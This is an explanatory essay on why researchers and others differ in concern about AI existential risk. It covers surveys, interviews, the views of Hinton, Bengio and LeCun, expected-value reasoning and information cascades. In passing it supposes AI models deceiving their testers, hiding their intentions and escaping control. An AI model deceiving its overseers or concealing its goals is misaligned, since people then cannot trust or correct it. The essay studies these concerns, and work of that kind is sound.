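In the 2022 survey, researchers with no more than five years of experience considered high-level machine intelligence riskier than more experienced researchers did. According to *Analysis of AI safety surveys*, Marius Hobbhahn, a doctoral student who had talked to more than 100 academics about AI safety, also had the impression that those with less experience were more sympathetic to concerns about existential risk.

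This is what Jordan would expect if experience reassures people. But years in the field may be a poor measure of hands-on work, and people with more years may even do less of it. Doctoral students and junior engineers run many of the experiments, while senior researchers spend much of their time supervising, applying for money and reviewing papers. If so, the junior researchers are closest to the technology and their supervisors are one step removed, as in MacKenzie's trough. The same result would then suggest that hands-on work makes people more worried.

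Newer researchers' greater concern may also reflect when they entered the field. Anyone with up to five years of experience in 2022 had started around 2017 or later. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Newer researchers have therefore known AI mainly as a field in which larger models keep getting better, while someone who started in the 1990s has seen several promising methods stall. If this explains the difference, the newer researchers may stay more concerned as they gain experience, whereas Jordan would expect their concern to fade. A survey taken at one time can't show which will happen. People who already worry about AI may also choose the field because of that worry.

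Greater knowledge of the safety literature is a less likely explanation. In Gates's interviews, senior researchers were more likely than junior ones to have heard of AI safety and alignment, with a correlation of about 0.25. The interviews also did not confirm that younger people are more concerned. Those who rejected the arguments were, if anything, a couple of years younger than those who accepted them. But the interviews contain little information about senior academics, because the median age was about 30 and only three interviewees were full professors.

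Some of the patterns could also be due to chance. The reanalysis of the 2022 survey covers four questions and six ways of dividing the respondents. This allows up to 24 comparisons, several of them between more than two groups, so one or more could easily look significant by chance. The charts show error bars of one standard error, and a difference just large enough to separate two such bars can arise by chance about one time in six. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* itself warns that the studies it covers have not had "rigorous analytical examination".

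One of the differences it describes did not reappear in 2023. In 2022, researchers with first degrees from North America gave significantly higher probabilities of high-level machine intelligence turning out badly than those with first degrees from Europe or Asia. In 2023, the median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% for both North America and Asia, and on the question about extinction, the Asian median was higher, at 10% compared with 5%. The finding about junior researchers could be more robust, but Grace and colleagues do not report a comparison of risk estimates by experience for 2023. They report that time in the field had no significant effect on when people expected high-level machine intelligence.

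#### University rank and citations

The strongest link between concern and professional standing comes from the interviews. Gates counted researchers as sympathetic if they considered both the alignment argument and the instrumental convergence argument valid. Sympathy had a Spearman (rank-order) correlation of −0.37 with the ranking of the researcher's university. The best university is number 1, so the negative correlation means that sympathetic researchers tended to work at higher-ranked universities.

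The correlation is based on only 67 people, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.14 to −0.56. If sympathy and ranking were unrelated, a correlation this strong would arise about once in 500 samples. But Gates examined "dozens of graphs and correlations", the exact number unknown, and did not correct for multiple comparisons. If there were 60 independent comparisons and no real relationships, the chance of at least one result this strong would be about 10%. The correlation is therefore much less certain than if it had been the only one tested, but it is still worth checking in a larger sample.

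Researchers at higher-ranked universities were also more likely to expect AGI eventually (a correlation of −0.27). This may explain part of the first result, but it doesn't independently confirm it, because the same people gave both answers and Gates thinks expecting AGI is almost a prerequisite for being concerned about it. Researchers at leading universities may see more of the best systems and so find AGI more plausible. They may also be more likely to know someone who works on AI safety.

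Interviewees who rejected the arguments also had a lower average h-index than those who accepted them. A researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each. The averages depend heavily on a few highly cited people. Without one extreme outlier, the mean was about 14.5, the median was only 8, and the highest value was 87. Adding one person with an h-index of 87 to thirty typical interviewees would raise the group's average by more than two points.

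If the researchers with the best credentials differed from the others at all, they were more sympathetic to concerns about AI risk, which fits poorly with the view that worried researchers are mostly naive outsiders. These results don't show that the best-credentialed researchers had more hands-on experience, since a theorist can have a very high h-index without ever having trained a large model, and an excellent engineer may never publish.

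#### Subfield

If working with particular kinds of systems affects people's views, views should differ between subfields. Gates found researchers in reinforcement learning more sympathetic to the arguments, and those in computer vision and optimisation less interested in alignment. A plausible reason is that people in reinforcement learning train programs to pursue rewards and regularly see them earn the reward in unintended ways, whereas a program that labels photographs has no plans that switching it off would disrupt.

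However, Gates calls the subfield analyses "chaotic" and says people should not trust them. One problem is that the results depended on how people were assigned to subfields. Most deep-learning researchers did not accept the alignment argument when the analysis classified them by what they said about their work in interviews, but 65% of the 26 identified from their websites and Google Scholar profiles did. Under both methods, most researchers in computer vision and in natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots, did not accept the argument.

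Under both methods, the analysis placed no language researchers among the people who expected AGI within fifty years. These interviews took place only months before ChatGPT made language models famous. If hands-on work gave people early warning, we might have expected language researchers to be among the first to notice. But there were few of them, and many probably worked on tasks such as translation with much smaller models, so we can infer little from their forecasts about the people who were building GPT-4 at the time.

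### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Hinton had worked on neural networks for about fifty years when he began warning about AI in 2023, so experience with the technology alone did not make him concerned. He told The New York Times that May that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so. The reasons he gave in interviews were partly technical. GPT-4 had perhaps a trillion connections, compared with around 100 trillion in a human brain, yet it contained far more knowledge than any one person has. He concluded that the method used to train neural networks might be better than the brain's way of learning. He also pointed out that thousands of copies of a digital model can share what each one learns, while people have to teach one another slowly.

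These observations are about how capable the systems could become. Hinton's argument that they would be dangerous was close to instrumental convergence. He did not claim in 2023 to have seen a model try to take control from its designers. Someone who had never trained a network could repeat his comparison with the brain, but his experience probably affected how much the comparison surprised him. He had long assumed that making neural networks more like the brain would make them better, and GPT-4 made him doubt this.

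Bengio had come across the arguments years earlier, including in Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, but says he did not take them seriously enough. In an August 2023 essay on his website, he describes how ChatGPT changed his mind. He had expected human-level AI to be decades or even centuries away, and came to think it could arrive within five to twenty years. Like Hinton, he changed his mind after observing progress in AI, but his reasons for expecting danger came from arguments he already knew.

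Bengio gives feelings a larger role than Hinton does. He thinks researchers want to see their work as good for the world, so it is painful for them to accept that it might contribute to a catastrophe. By his account, this helped him ignore the arguments until thinking about the future of his children and grandson made it impossible to carry on as before and pushed him to act.

His case also suggests that an argument can affect someone long after they read it. A researcher who finds instrumental convergence plausible but expects AGI in a hundred years may become concerned when a new model leads her to shorten her forecast to fifteen, without reading anything new. A survey taken five minutes or even six months after she read the argument would have recorded no change. Because her concern depended on both the argument and the model, it is difficult to attribute it to either one.

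LeCun has experience with neural networks similar to Hinton's and Bengio's, and led AI research at Meta while the company was training large language models. He considers much the same systems as they do, but emphasises the systems' limitations. He thinks models that learn mainly from text understand the physical world poorly, cannot plan reliably, and will not reach human-level intelligence without a new design. These are technical judgements, but he has an interest in being right, because he now runs a company developing an alternative.

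His other main reason for not worrying is an argument that a desire to dominate does not come automatically with intelligence, and that engineers can build systems whose goals and safeguards keep them under control. Experience may have made him confident in engineering, but nobody has yet tested these safeguards on a system much smarter than people. Hinton's pessimism about control is also untested on such a system. Both know a great deal about how neural networks learn, but they disagree largely about future systems that neither has been able to study.

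None of the three needed to train the most advanced models himself to form his opinion. OpenAI built the systems that did most to change Bengio's mind, and he could judge them only as a very knowledgeable outsider. Hinton and Bengio therefore resemble Lahsen's expert users more than her modellers. Their cases support the claim that technical understanding affects how people interpret a new system more strongly than the claim that hands-on work with it produces concern.

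Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are only three famous researchers, so their cases can't show how common concern or scepticism is in the field. All three also explained their views after the fact, and people tend to remember a change of mind as more orderly than it was. Their cases still show that people with deep technical experience can be concerned, as Hinton and Bengio are, or sceptical, as LeCun is. Any explanation in which understanding neural networks determines whether someone is concerned has to treat at least one of them as an exception.

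### What employees of AI companies think

The views of staff at the leading AI companies would be most useful here, because some of them train the most capable models and see how they behave before release. In July 2026, employees published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter about the pace of advanced AI development. It had over 1,100 signatories at launch and 1,386 later.

The 1,386 signatures are good evidence that concern about the pace of AI is not limited to outsiders or to a handful of employees who resign. They don't show what a typical employee thinks. For that, we would need to know how many people could have signed, since 1,386 is 28% of 5,000 but only 7% of 20,000. The number of signatories who do hands-on work is smaller, because AI companies also employ lawyers, salespeople and recruiters. We would have to count how many signatories train or test models and how many of their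 immediate colleagues did not sign.

Even the exact share of employees who signed would leave the views of the others unknown. If 10% sign a letter, another 30% might agree with it but stay silent because they dislike petitions or fear for their jobs, but that silent group could just as easily be 80%. The later increase of up to 286 signatures is just as hard to interpret, since people may have become more worried or may only have heard about the letter from a colleague.

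People may also agree with a letter about pace without expecting extinction. One employee may sign because she has seen a model deceive its testers, another because he thinks security teams need more time, and a third because the technology is threatening people's jobs. All three are concerned in some sense, but only the first is an example of hands-on work leading to worry about loss of control. A signature doesn't show the signer's reason, and a sceptic who wants more time for ordinary testing could sign too.

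An anonymous survey of everyone at a company would be much more informative. Staff would report their probability of existential catastrophe, their role, how long they have worked with unreleased models, and whether they were already concerned when they joined. The last answer would help separate the effect of the work from selection into the job. Surveying the same people again a year later, including those who had left, would be even better. If work with new models makes people concerned, engineers who test them should become more worried than colleagues who joined with similar views but work on something else.

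The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a chance to make such a comparison. If concern comes from seeing systems behave dangerously, people who studied the agents' actions in detail should have changed their estimates of the risk more than people who read about them in the news. If detailed study mainly reveals mistakes that engineers can fix, as LeCun maintains, they should have become less worried than those readers. But the latest AI Impacts survey predates the incident, and the Cybernews poll that followed it is too small to usefully compare people who train models with people who do not.

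## Abstract reasoning about probabilities and stakes

People who let general arguments and calculations guide their decisions may be more likely to act on AI risk than people who wait for evidence they can see. This is plausible, and people who devote themselves to reducing existential risk do think about human extinction in unusual ways. But no published study appears to have tested whether individuals who rely more on such calculations are more concerned about AI. Some people who reason this way are unconcerned because they use different numbers.

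The hypothesis combines two habits, and a person can easily have one without the other. Trusting abstract arguments affects how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is, while multiplying probabilities by stakes affects what they do about it, even if they think it very unlikely.

### The expected-value argument

The expected value of an action is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) compare saving one life for certain with a 10% chance of saving 1,000. The gamble saves 100 lives on average, so expected value theory favours it, even though it will probably save nobody.

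About eight billion people are alive today, so a 1% chance that AI kills all of them amounts to 80 million expected deaths, comparable to the death toll of the Second World War. Safety research that reduced the chance from 1% to 0.9% would save eight million expected lives.

A funding decision should depend on how much the research would reduce the risk, not on the size of the risk. Suppose the research costs $1 billion and a health charity can save a life for $5,000. The charity would save 200,000 people with the same money. The research would do better if it lowered the risk by more than 0.0025 percentage points. That threshold seems low, but nobody knows how to measure such a small change, and the research might achieve nothing or even help companies build dangerous systems sooner. Someone can therefore accept this method and still give the money to the charity.

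The argument becomes more extreme if it includes people not yet born. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that humanity's future could contain at least ten million billion lives, a figure he calls conservative. On that estimate, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a hundred million would save 100 million expected lives. An article from global dis:connect, a humanities research centre in Munich, quotes Bostrom's claim that cutting the risk by even a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth vastly more than a billion lives.

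Critics find this logic dangerous. Émile Torres, a philosopher and former member of the movement, warns in the magazine Farsight that people who combine utopian goals with utilitarian reasoning may accept almost any sacrifice to prevent an existential threat. However, concern about AI does not require such enormous numbers. Bengio's view that even a 1% chance of disaster is unacceptable makes sense even if one counts only the people alive now.

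### Habits that lead people to reject the argument

Many people treat a small enough probability as zero. This is often sensible, because there are too many remote dangers to investigate them all. But whether a danger gets ignored depends on how someone divides up the risks. Ten independent risks of 0.5% may each seem negligible, yet the chance that at least one happens is almost 5%. People also apply this rule inconsistently, since they wear seat belts even though the chance of dying on a single car journey is usually below one in a million.

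Others wait until a technology has done visible harm. This works well when early failures are small enough to learn from, as with most consumer products, but badly when the first serious failure is irreversible. People disagree about whether AI will give enough warning. Waiting makes more sense for someone who expects many incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face before anything worse happens than for someone who expects a capable system to hide its intentions.

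Simple arithmetic gives people a reason to distrust long arguments. If a catastrophe requires five things to happen, and each has an 80% chance once the previous ones have happened, the overall chance is 33%. If each has a 50% chance, the overall chance is only 3%. Two people who differ moderately about every step can differ by a factor of ten about the conclusion. The calculation can mislead if a catastrophe could happen in several ways, since ruling out one of them leaves the rest. Reassuring arguments can also have many steps. If safety depends on companies testing their systems, noticing the problem, admitting it and fixing it, and each step has an 80% chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance that all four happen is only 41%.

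People who think catastrophe likely often complain that sceptical researchers are cautious in their predictions when they should be cautious in their decisions. Predicting that AI will change the world only modestly may sound conservative, but a conservative decision would allow for that prediction being wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated the difference in 2001 with a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes that half as many drivers as expected will pay the toll, whereas a cautious engineer makes the bridge strong enough for ten times as many.

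They also blame other habits of mind. Researchers may be waiting for an unmistakable warning that will never come, or assuming that future systems will resemble the ones they know. Extinction may seem so abstract that people who would be horrified by one child's death can discuss the end of humanity calmly.

This explanation assumes that sceptical researchers have a probability in mind and fail to act on it, but many may have no such probability. A researcher who distrusts abstract arguments may never have considered extinction a possibility, and may write "5%" in a survey only because someone asked for a number. It would then be odd to accuse her of ignoring a 5% risk. Telling her to multiply 5% by eight billion probably won't persuade her, because she doubts the 5%. This objection is fairly convincing because people's estimates vary greatly with the format of the question.

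The distinction between cautious predictions and cautious decisions works better when everyone already takes the danger seriously. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many health officials lacked good evidence that masks helped, so they did not recommend them to the public. They could have made the same prediction and still recommended masks, since wearing one was unlikely to do much harm.

### The philosophy approach and the engineering approach

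In *More Is Different for AI* (2022), Jacob Steinhardt contrasts an engineering approach, which starts from existing systems, with a philosophy approach, which considers very advanced ones. The two differ mainly in what they count as evidence. He explains that engineers also look at minor problems that are likely to get worse. Philosophers use thought experiments such as Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because its designers gave it no other goal.

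Engineers and philosophers can both conclude that AI systems with the wrong objectives are a growing problem. Engineers might base this on Facebook's recommendation system, and philosophers on a general argument. But the philosophers are more confident that the problem is large, and think it could threaten humanity's existence.

People who take the engineering approach also disagree with those who take the philosophy approach about which problems are worth fixing. For example, a self-driving car may fail on a road unlike any in its training data. Someone with the engineering approach sees an important safety problem. Someone with the philosophy approach may expect more data to solve it, and worries more about tasks for which people could not provide correct examples even in principle, perhaps because the system understands the task better than they do.

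Steinhardt began closer to engineering, and estimates that the median machine-learning researcher has roughly 0% sympathy for the philosophy approach. He came to think that engineers should take thought experiments more seriously because they have repeatedly seen machine-learning systems gain qualitatively new abilities as the systems grew. *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, the next post in his series, compares this with the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 argument that large collections of simple parts can behave in unexpected ways. If the pattern continues, some dangerous behaviour may be absent from every system that engineers can test today. But he also argues, against the philosophers, that well-chosen experiments on current systems reveal a lot about future ones.

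Some engineers are open to abstract arguments. When Gates and Burns asked machine-learning researchers to rate introductions to AI safety, the researchers liked *More Is Different for AI* best, although it defends thought experiments. The labels "philosophy" and "engineering" are also debatable. One reader of the series wondered whether thought experiments belong to philosophy at all, and denied that people concerned about existential risk use a broad engineering approach. Aircraft engineers analyse failures that have never happened, so waiting for harm is hardly typical of engineering as a whole.

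Steinhardt based the contrast on his own experience and did not measure how common either approach is. Field found two clusters of opinion that resemble this contrast, but Field asked what people believe about AI, and someone could reach either set of beliefs by either kind of reasoning. The long debate between forecasters is better evidence, because sceptics were unmoved by theory but said that dangerous behaviour in real systems would change their minds. Many of these sceptics were superforecasters, who regularly work with explicit probabilities, so being comfortable with probabilities evidently does not make people trust abstract arguments about AI.

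### What psychologists have measured

Schubert and colleagues studied how people judge the stakes by adapting a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers wanted to know which step people consider worse, the one from no catastrophe to 80% or the one from 80% to 100%. Judged by the number of deaths, the first step is four times as bad. Someone who cares more about humanity's lost future will say the final step is worse, because nobody can rebuild after it. The researchers describe people who judge the final step to be worse as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

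Some participants also received a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, or a description of a wonderful future that would follow if humanity survived. The percentages below are shares of those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order.

| Group | No prompt | Reminder of the long term | Wonderful future |
|---|---|---|---|
| British adults | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| American adults | 19% | 39% | 67% |
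| Oxford students | 37% | not tested | 77% |
| People whose top cause is reducing existential risk | 86% | not tested | 95% |

The difference between the public and people committed to reducing existential risk is very large, even though the 86% comes from only 28 people and the true share could plausibly be from about 70% to 95%. But the difference does not show that these people cared about the distant future before they committed to reducing existential risk. Parfit's thought experiment is well known among effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, so many participants had probably seen it before and knew what Parfit thought. The study also covered existential risk in general, and some participants may have worried mainly about engineered diseases rather than AI.

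People who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The test measures whether people stop and think before accepting an intuitive answer (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024, *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*). In a well-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

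The relationship between test scores and finding extinction uniquely bad is weak. Schubert and colleagues report odds ratios of 1.6 in Britain and 1.2 in the United States, but the British figure seems to be a misprint for 1.16, which matches the coefficient of 0.15 printed next to it. If so, each extra point on the test would raise a British participant's chance of holding this view from, say, 24% to 27%. The researchers did not ask participants how worried they were about AI.

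In *The Longtermism Beliefs Scale*, Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2023) asked Americans recruited online about AI and about longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future is an important moral responsibility. In the first study, of 397 people, support for longtermism had a correlation of 0.14 with concern about unaligned AI, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. In the second, of 402, people who supported longtermism more tended to rank AI lower among six threats (a correlation of −0.20). This may be because they ranked climate change higher, which pushes other threats down the list. In the third, of 903, people rated each threat separately, and those who supported longtermism more tended to be more concerned about the threats other than AI.

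Longtermism therefore does not seem to make ordinary people more concerned about AI. But the longtermism scale is a poor measure of abstract reasoning. Participants rated whether people should think about future generations, and the average answer in the second study was about 6 out of 7. Someone can agree with that because she has grandchildren, without ever calculating an expected value.

*Mapping the Moral Architecture of Effective and Extraordinary Altruism* compared 119 effective altruists with typical adults and with people who had shown exceptional altruism, for example by giving a kidney to a stranger. The effective altruists were more utilitarian than either group, in that they were more willing to accept harm to a few people for the benefit of many. This is not surprising, since the researchers selected them for their commitment to doing as much good as possible. *Intergenerational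 concern relates to constructive coping and emotional reactions to climate change* likewise describes longtermists as more utilitarian than others. Neither finding shows whether utilitarians worry more about AI.

Coleman and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on expected-value reasoning, although it concerned extinction from any cause. They randomly assigned 568 Americans to receive either 10 to 15 minutes of training or none. The training taught people to multiply the probability of a disaster by its harm, using examples such as an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands. Most trainees learned the method, and 85% solved at least two of three practice problems.

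The training did not make people give extinction a higher priority. On a scale from −3 (strongly prefer other issues, such as healthcare) to +3 (strongly prefer reducing extinction risk), the averages were −0.69 with training and −0.68 without. The groups were large enough that an effect of more than about a quarter of a point is unlikely. The training also lowered the median estimate of the chance of extinction this century from 12% to 5%. Perhaps trainees thought more carefully, or perhaps they took the unlikely eruption as a hint that small numbers were appropriate.

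Another experiment by the same team, with 1,000 people, made the stakes more vivid. Half of the participants first considered how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. When asked the same question about human extinction, this group gave a median answer of 9.5%, compared with 20% among those who had not considered the city. The priority people gave to extinction again hardly changed.

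These results are evidence against the idea that people would give extinction more priority if someone taught them the calculation. They are weaker evidence about people who have used it for years, since a few minutes of training cannot create a lasting habit. To test the hypothesis properly, researchers would have to measure how people choose between a certain benefit and a gamble with a higher expected value, and separately ask them how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and how much priority they give it. If the habit matters, people who favour such gambles should give AI a higher priority than others who think a catastrophe is equally likely.

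### Effective altruists who doubt the risk

Effective altruists are an obvious group in which to look for abstract reasoning about probabilities and stakes, but many of them do not consider AI the most important cause. Schubert and colleagues recruited 196 people through an effective altruism newsletter and online groups about existential risk, and only 83 named existential risk as their most important cause. The others may still have been worried about it.

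For *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* (2022), Lukas Trötzmüller interviewed 22 skeptical effective altruists about their reasons. They either thought it implausible that general AI would cause extinction without human malice or believed that their movement overrated AI safety. About 40% had spent at least 100 hours on the subject, and 45% worked with AI for at least part of their job.

Several people who are not concerned about AI risk also weighed costs against benefits, but disagreed with concerned colleagues about how likely a catastrophe is or whether the money would help prevent it. One said that people should certainly work on AI safety if resources were unlimited, but that resources are finite and the risk is vanishingly small. Another compared prizes for imagining future AI worlds with the number of children the money could save. A third thought that small research institutes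 could achieve little because they had no access to the most capable models.

Others rejected the abstract arguments themselves. One believed that present methods lack some essential ingredient of intelligence, so progress with them doesn't indicate how close AGI is. Another pointed out how many things would have to go wrong. Some wanted concrete examples of AI systems that had already misbehaved. Steinhardt attributes this attitude to engineers, but these people belong to a movement known for philosophical arguments.

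Trötzmüller advertised for people who thought the concern overblown and did not count how often each argument came up, so the interviews cannot show how common such doubts are among effective altruists. He also conducted them before the release of ChatGPT, and some of the doubts now seem less plausible, such as one participant's prediction that a computer would never do more than repeat an expert's answer to a complex question. But the interviews show that a person can share the movement's way of thinking, know the subject reasonably well and remain unconvinced.

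According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel considered work on AI one of the best ways to improve the long-term future, but thought that the classic arguments about AI accidents had received too little scrutiny given how much people were investing because of them. He noted that few people besides Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written about such accidents.

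### Who worried first

Effective altruists sometimes say that the first people to worry about AI were mathematicians, philosophers and people from several other fields, and that computer scientists resisted the worry. If this is right, abstract thinkers may have been quicker to accept the argument. It would also count against the theory that computer scientists invented the danger to make their work seem important.

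The early history partly supports the claim. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want, and I. J. Good, also a mathematician, described in 1965 how an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Bostrom is a philosopher, and Yudkowsky is self-taught. But Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, was a founder of computer science as well as a mathematician. Steve Omohundro, who set out a version of the instrumental convergence argument in 2008, is a computer scientist. So is Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who called AI the leading risk of the century in 2011.

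To tell whether mathematicians and philosophers were more likely to become concerned, we would need to know what share of each profession came across the argument and what share of those accepted it. Nobody seems to have counted. A list of famous names can't show this, because almost all mathematicians and philosophers ignored the subject. Early supporters also met through the same mailing lists and institutes, so a few philosophers could have brought in others through friendship. The origin of the idea also doesn't explain who believes it now, when around half of the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey put the risk at 10% or more.

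### Pascal's mugging

One of Trötzmüller's interviewees called AI extinction scenarios "an instance of Pascal's mugging, as we don't have enough evidence". Yudkowsky coined the name in 2007, after Blaise Pascal's argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. In one version, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to use magic powers to kill a hundred billion billion people if you refuse. You think the chance that he is telling the truth is one in a million billion. The expected number of deaths is still 100,000, so by a simple calculation, you should hand over the wallet. If you hesitate, he can just threaten more people.

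Most people conclude that something is wrong with the calculation, though philosophers disagree about what. One solution is to ignore extremely small probabilities. Another is to doubt larger threats more, so that the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

The charge could apply to someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is almost impossible but still puts it first because of all the people who might live in the future, but not to people who put the probability at 10% or more. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 57% of audience members put the risk at 40% or higher before the talk. If these people are right about the probability, they need no unusual theory to justify concern, since hardly anyone would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing. Some of the most worried people agree that AI would not deserve much attention if catastrophe were very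 unlikely.

One person's chance of preventing a catastrophe may be very small. Suppose a researcher thinks her career has a one in ten million chance of preventing the deaths of eight billion people. The expected benefit is 800 lives, but she will almost certainly make no difference. The same is true of voting in a national election and of many other projects to which thousands of people contribute. Pascal's mugging is different because there is no reason to think that paying the mugger is more likely to save lives than refusing.

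The interviewee complained that evidence was missing, and a 10% estimate given without good reason does not resolve that complaint. Someone who calls the argument a Pascal's mugging still has to explain why the probability is tiny, perhaps because alignment is easy or because people could always switch the system off.

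## Deference to trusted people

Some people who worry about AI risk readily admit that they rely on the judgement of others. Nobody has measured how common this is, and the best evidence comes from effective altruists, who write about their own reasoning unusually often. Deferring can be sensible for each person and still leave a large group with very little evidence, because a listener may mistake repetitions of one opinion for independent opinions.

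### When deference is reasonable

Deference makes most sense when the question is hard, time is short and the trusted person has a record of being right. Suppose an engineer has one weekend to decide whether AI risk is serious enough to justify changing jobs. If she relies on her own reading, she has a 60% chance of reaching the right answer. A friend who has studied the subject for years has an 80% chance. She should probably adopt his view, even if she can't follow all his reasons.

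Track records are little help in deciding whom to trust about AI risk. A weather forecaster makes hundreds of checkable predictions a year, but nobody has a record of predicting human extinction. People therefore rely on substitutes, such as accurate short-term forecasts or deep knowledge of neural networks, and these favour different experts. After the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate, someone who trusts the superforecasters could end up with a risk estimate near 0.1%, and someone who trusts the concerned specialists with one near 20%.

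In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Goldman asks which experts people should trust. A newcomer may find this almost as hard to decide as whether AI is a serious risk.

### Five opinions or one

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 1% chance that AI poses a serious danger, which is odds of 1 to 99. She asks five advisers about it. She believes that someone who has examined the question is three times as likely to express concern if the danger is real as if it is not. Each independent adviser who has examined the question and expresses concern therefore multiplies her odds by 3, which is called the likelihood ratio.

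| Advisers who express concern | Odds multiplied by | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | 3% |
| Five who all copied one leader | 3 | 3% |
| Three independent, two who copied them | 27 | 21% |
| Five independent | 243 | 71% |

The listener hears the same five statements in the second and last rows, but those in the second row together provide no more evidence than the leader's opinion alone.

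She usually will not know whether her advisers copied, and even a slight suspicion makes a large difference. Suppose an independent adviser expresses concern 60% of the time if the danger is real and 20% of the time if it is not, which gives the ratio of 3. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that all five are repeating one leader, their unanimous concern should raise her estimate to only about 6%. Unanimity makes copying much more likely, because five independent people rarely agree completely.

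If one of the five advisers disagrees, her estimate should rise to 29%. Four concerned advisers out of five can be stronger evidence than five out of five because the disagreement, though it is evidence against the danger, also shows that the advisers are not all copying the same person.

### How an information cascade starts

People can end up copying one another even if everyone reasons well. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes how this happens when people decide one after another. Each person has some private evidence and can see what earlier people chose, but not the evidence behind their choices.

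Suppose researchers decide in turn whether AI risk is serious. Both answers are equally likely at the start, and each researcher's private evidence points to the right answer two times in three. A researcher whose overall evidence is evenly balanced follows her private evidence.

Anna goes first and decides that the risk is serious. Bilal can infer what her evidence was. If his own evidence agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two cancel out and he follows his own. Either way, his choice reveals his evidence. Suppose he agrees with Anna. Chen goes third and has evidence that the risk is not serious. He knows of two pieces of evidence on one side and one equally strong piece on the other, so the odds are 2 to 1 that Anna and Bilal are right. He rationally ignores his own evidence and agrees with them.

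Chen would have made the same choice whatever his evidence was, so the fourth person learns nothing from his choice. She is in the same position as Chen, and so is everyone after her. This is an information cascade, and only the first two people contributed evidence.

| Evidence of the first two people | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 4 in 9 | Everyone settles on the right answer |
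| Both wrong | 1 in 9 | Everyone settles on the wrong answer |
| One right and one wrong | 4 in 9 | The third person starts afresh |

If two people disagree, the process repeats with the next two, until a pair agrees. A matching pair is four times as likely to be right as wrong, so the group settles on the wrong answer one time in five. In the 1992 model, a person whose evidence is balanced tosses a coin instead. Chen then learns less from Bilal's agreement with Anna, and the group is wrong two times in seven.

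Someone who relied only on private evidence would be wrong one time in three, so joining the cascade still improves their accuracy. But the group does not become more accurate as it grows. A cascade of a thousand people is about as reliable as a majority vote among five independent people, which would be wrong 21% of the time. If all thousand revealed their evidence, the majority would almost certainly be right.

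A group can make worse decisions when the first person to decide is slightly better informed than the rest. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) notes that the second person will then follow the first immediately. If Anna goes first and is right 70% of the time, and everyone else is right 67% of the time, Bilal should agree with her even against his own evidence, and so should everybody after him. The whole group is then wrong whenever Anna is, which is 30% of the time, compared with 20% if she were no better informed than the others. Judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, avoided this problem by voting in inverse order of seniority.

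Cascades are also fragile, because the public evidence still consists of two private judgements however many people have joined. If someone publishes equally strong evidence on the other side, the next person has reason to consult her own evidence again. Concern that spread only through a cascade should therefore weaken quickly after good public objections. The concerned participants in the eight-week debate heard many objections, but their median estimate fell only a little. This does not look like a cascade, although people may also keep a view because their friends share it.

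In real discussions of AI risk, unlike in the model, people can give probabilities and reasons. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that cascades do not form if everyone's choice changes at least slightly with their private evidence. A researcher who says 12% when her friends say 20% reveals something about what she thinks. Cascades are more likely with yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to take a job in AI safety.

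The model may also be too optimistic in assuming that people recognise when others have copied. After eight matching choices, Chen's successors know that the evidence is worth only two private judgements, so they are 80% confident. Someone who mistakes all eight choices for independent judgements will put the odds at 256 to 1 and be more than 99% confident.

### What people say about their reasons

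In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Sam Clarke (2022) suspects that only a small fraction of people who state AI timelines, or forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, have formed their own assessment. He worries that people may be treating each other's forecasts as independent when they all come from the same ten or so people. He thinks the same may be true of estimates of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

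In October 2022, 91 users of the online forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum answered a survey about whom they deferred to most on AI timelines. They named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a detailed forecasting report, at least twice as often as anybody else. The next four were Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky. The organisers grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together in part of the analysis because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments.

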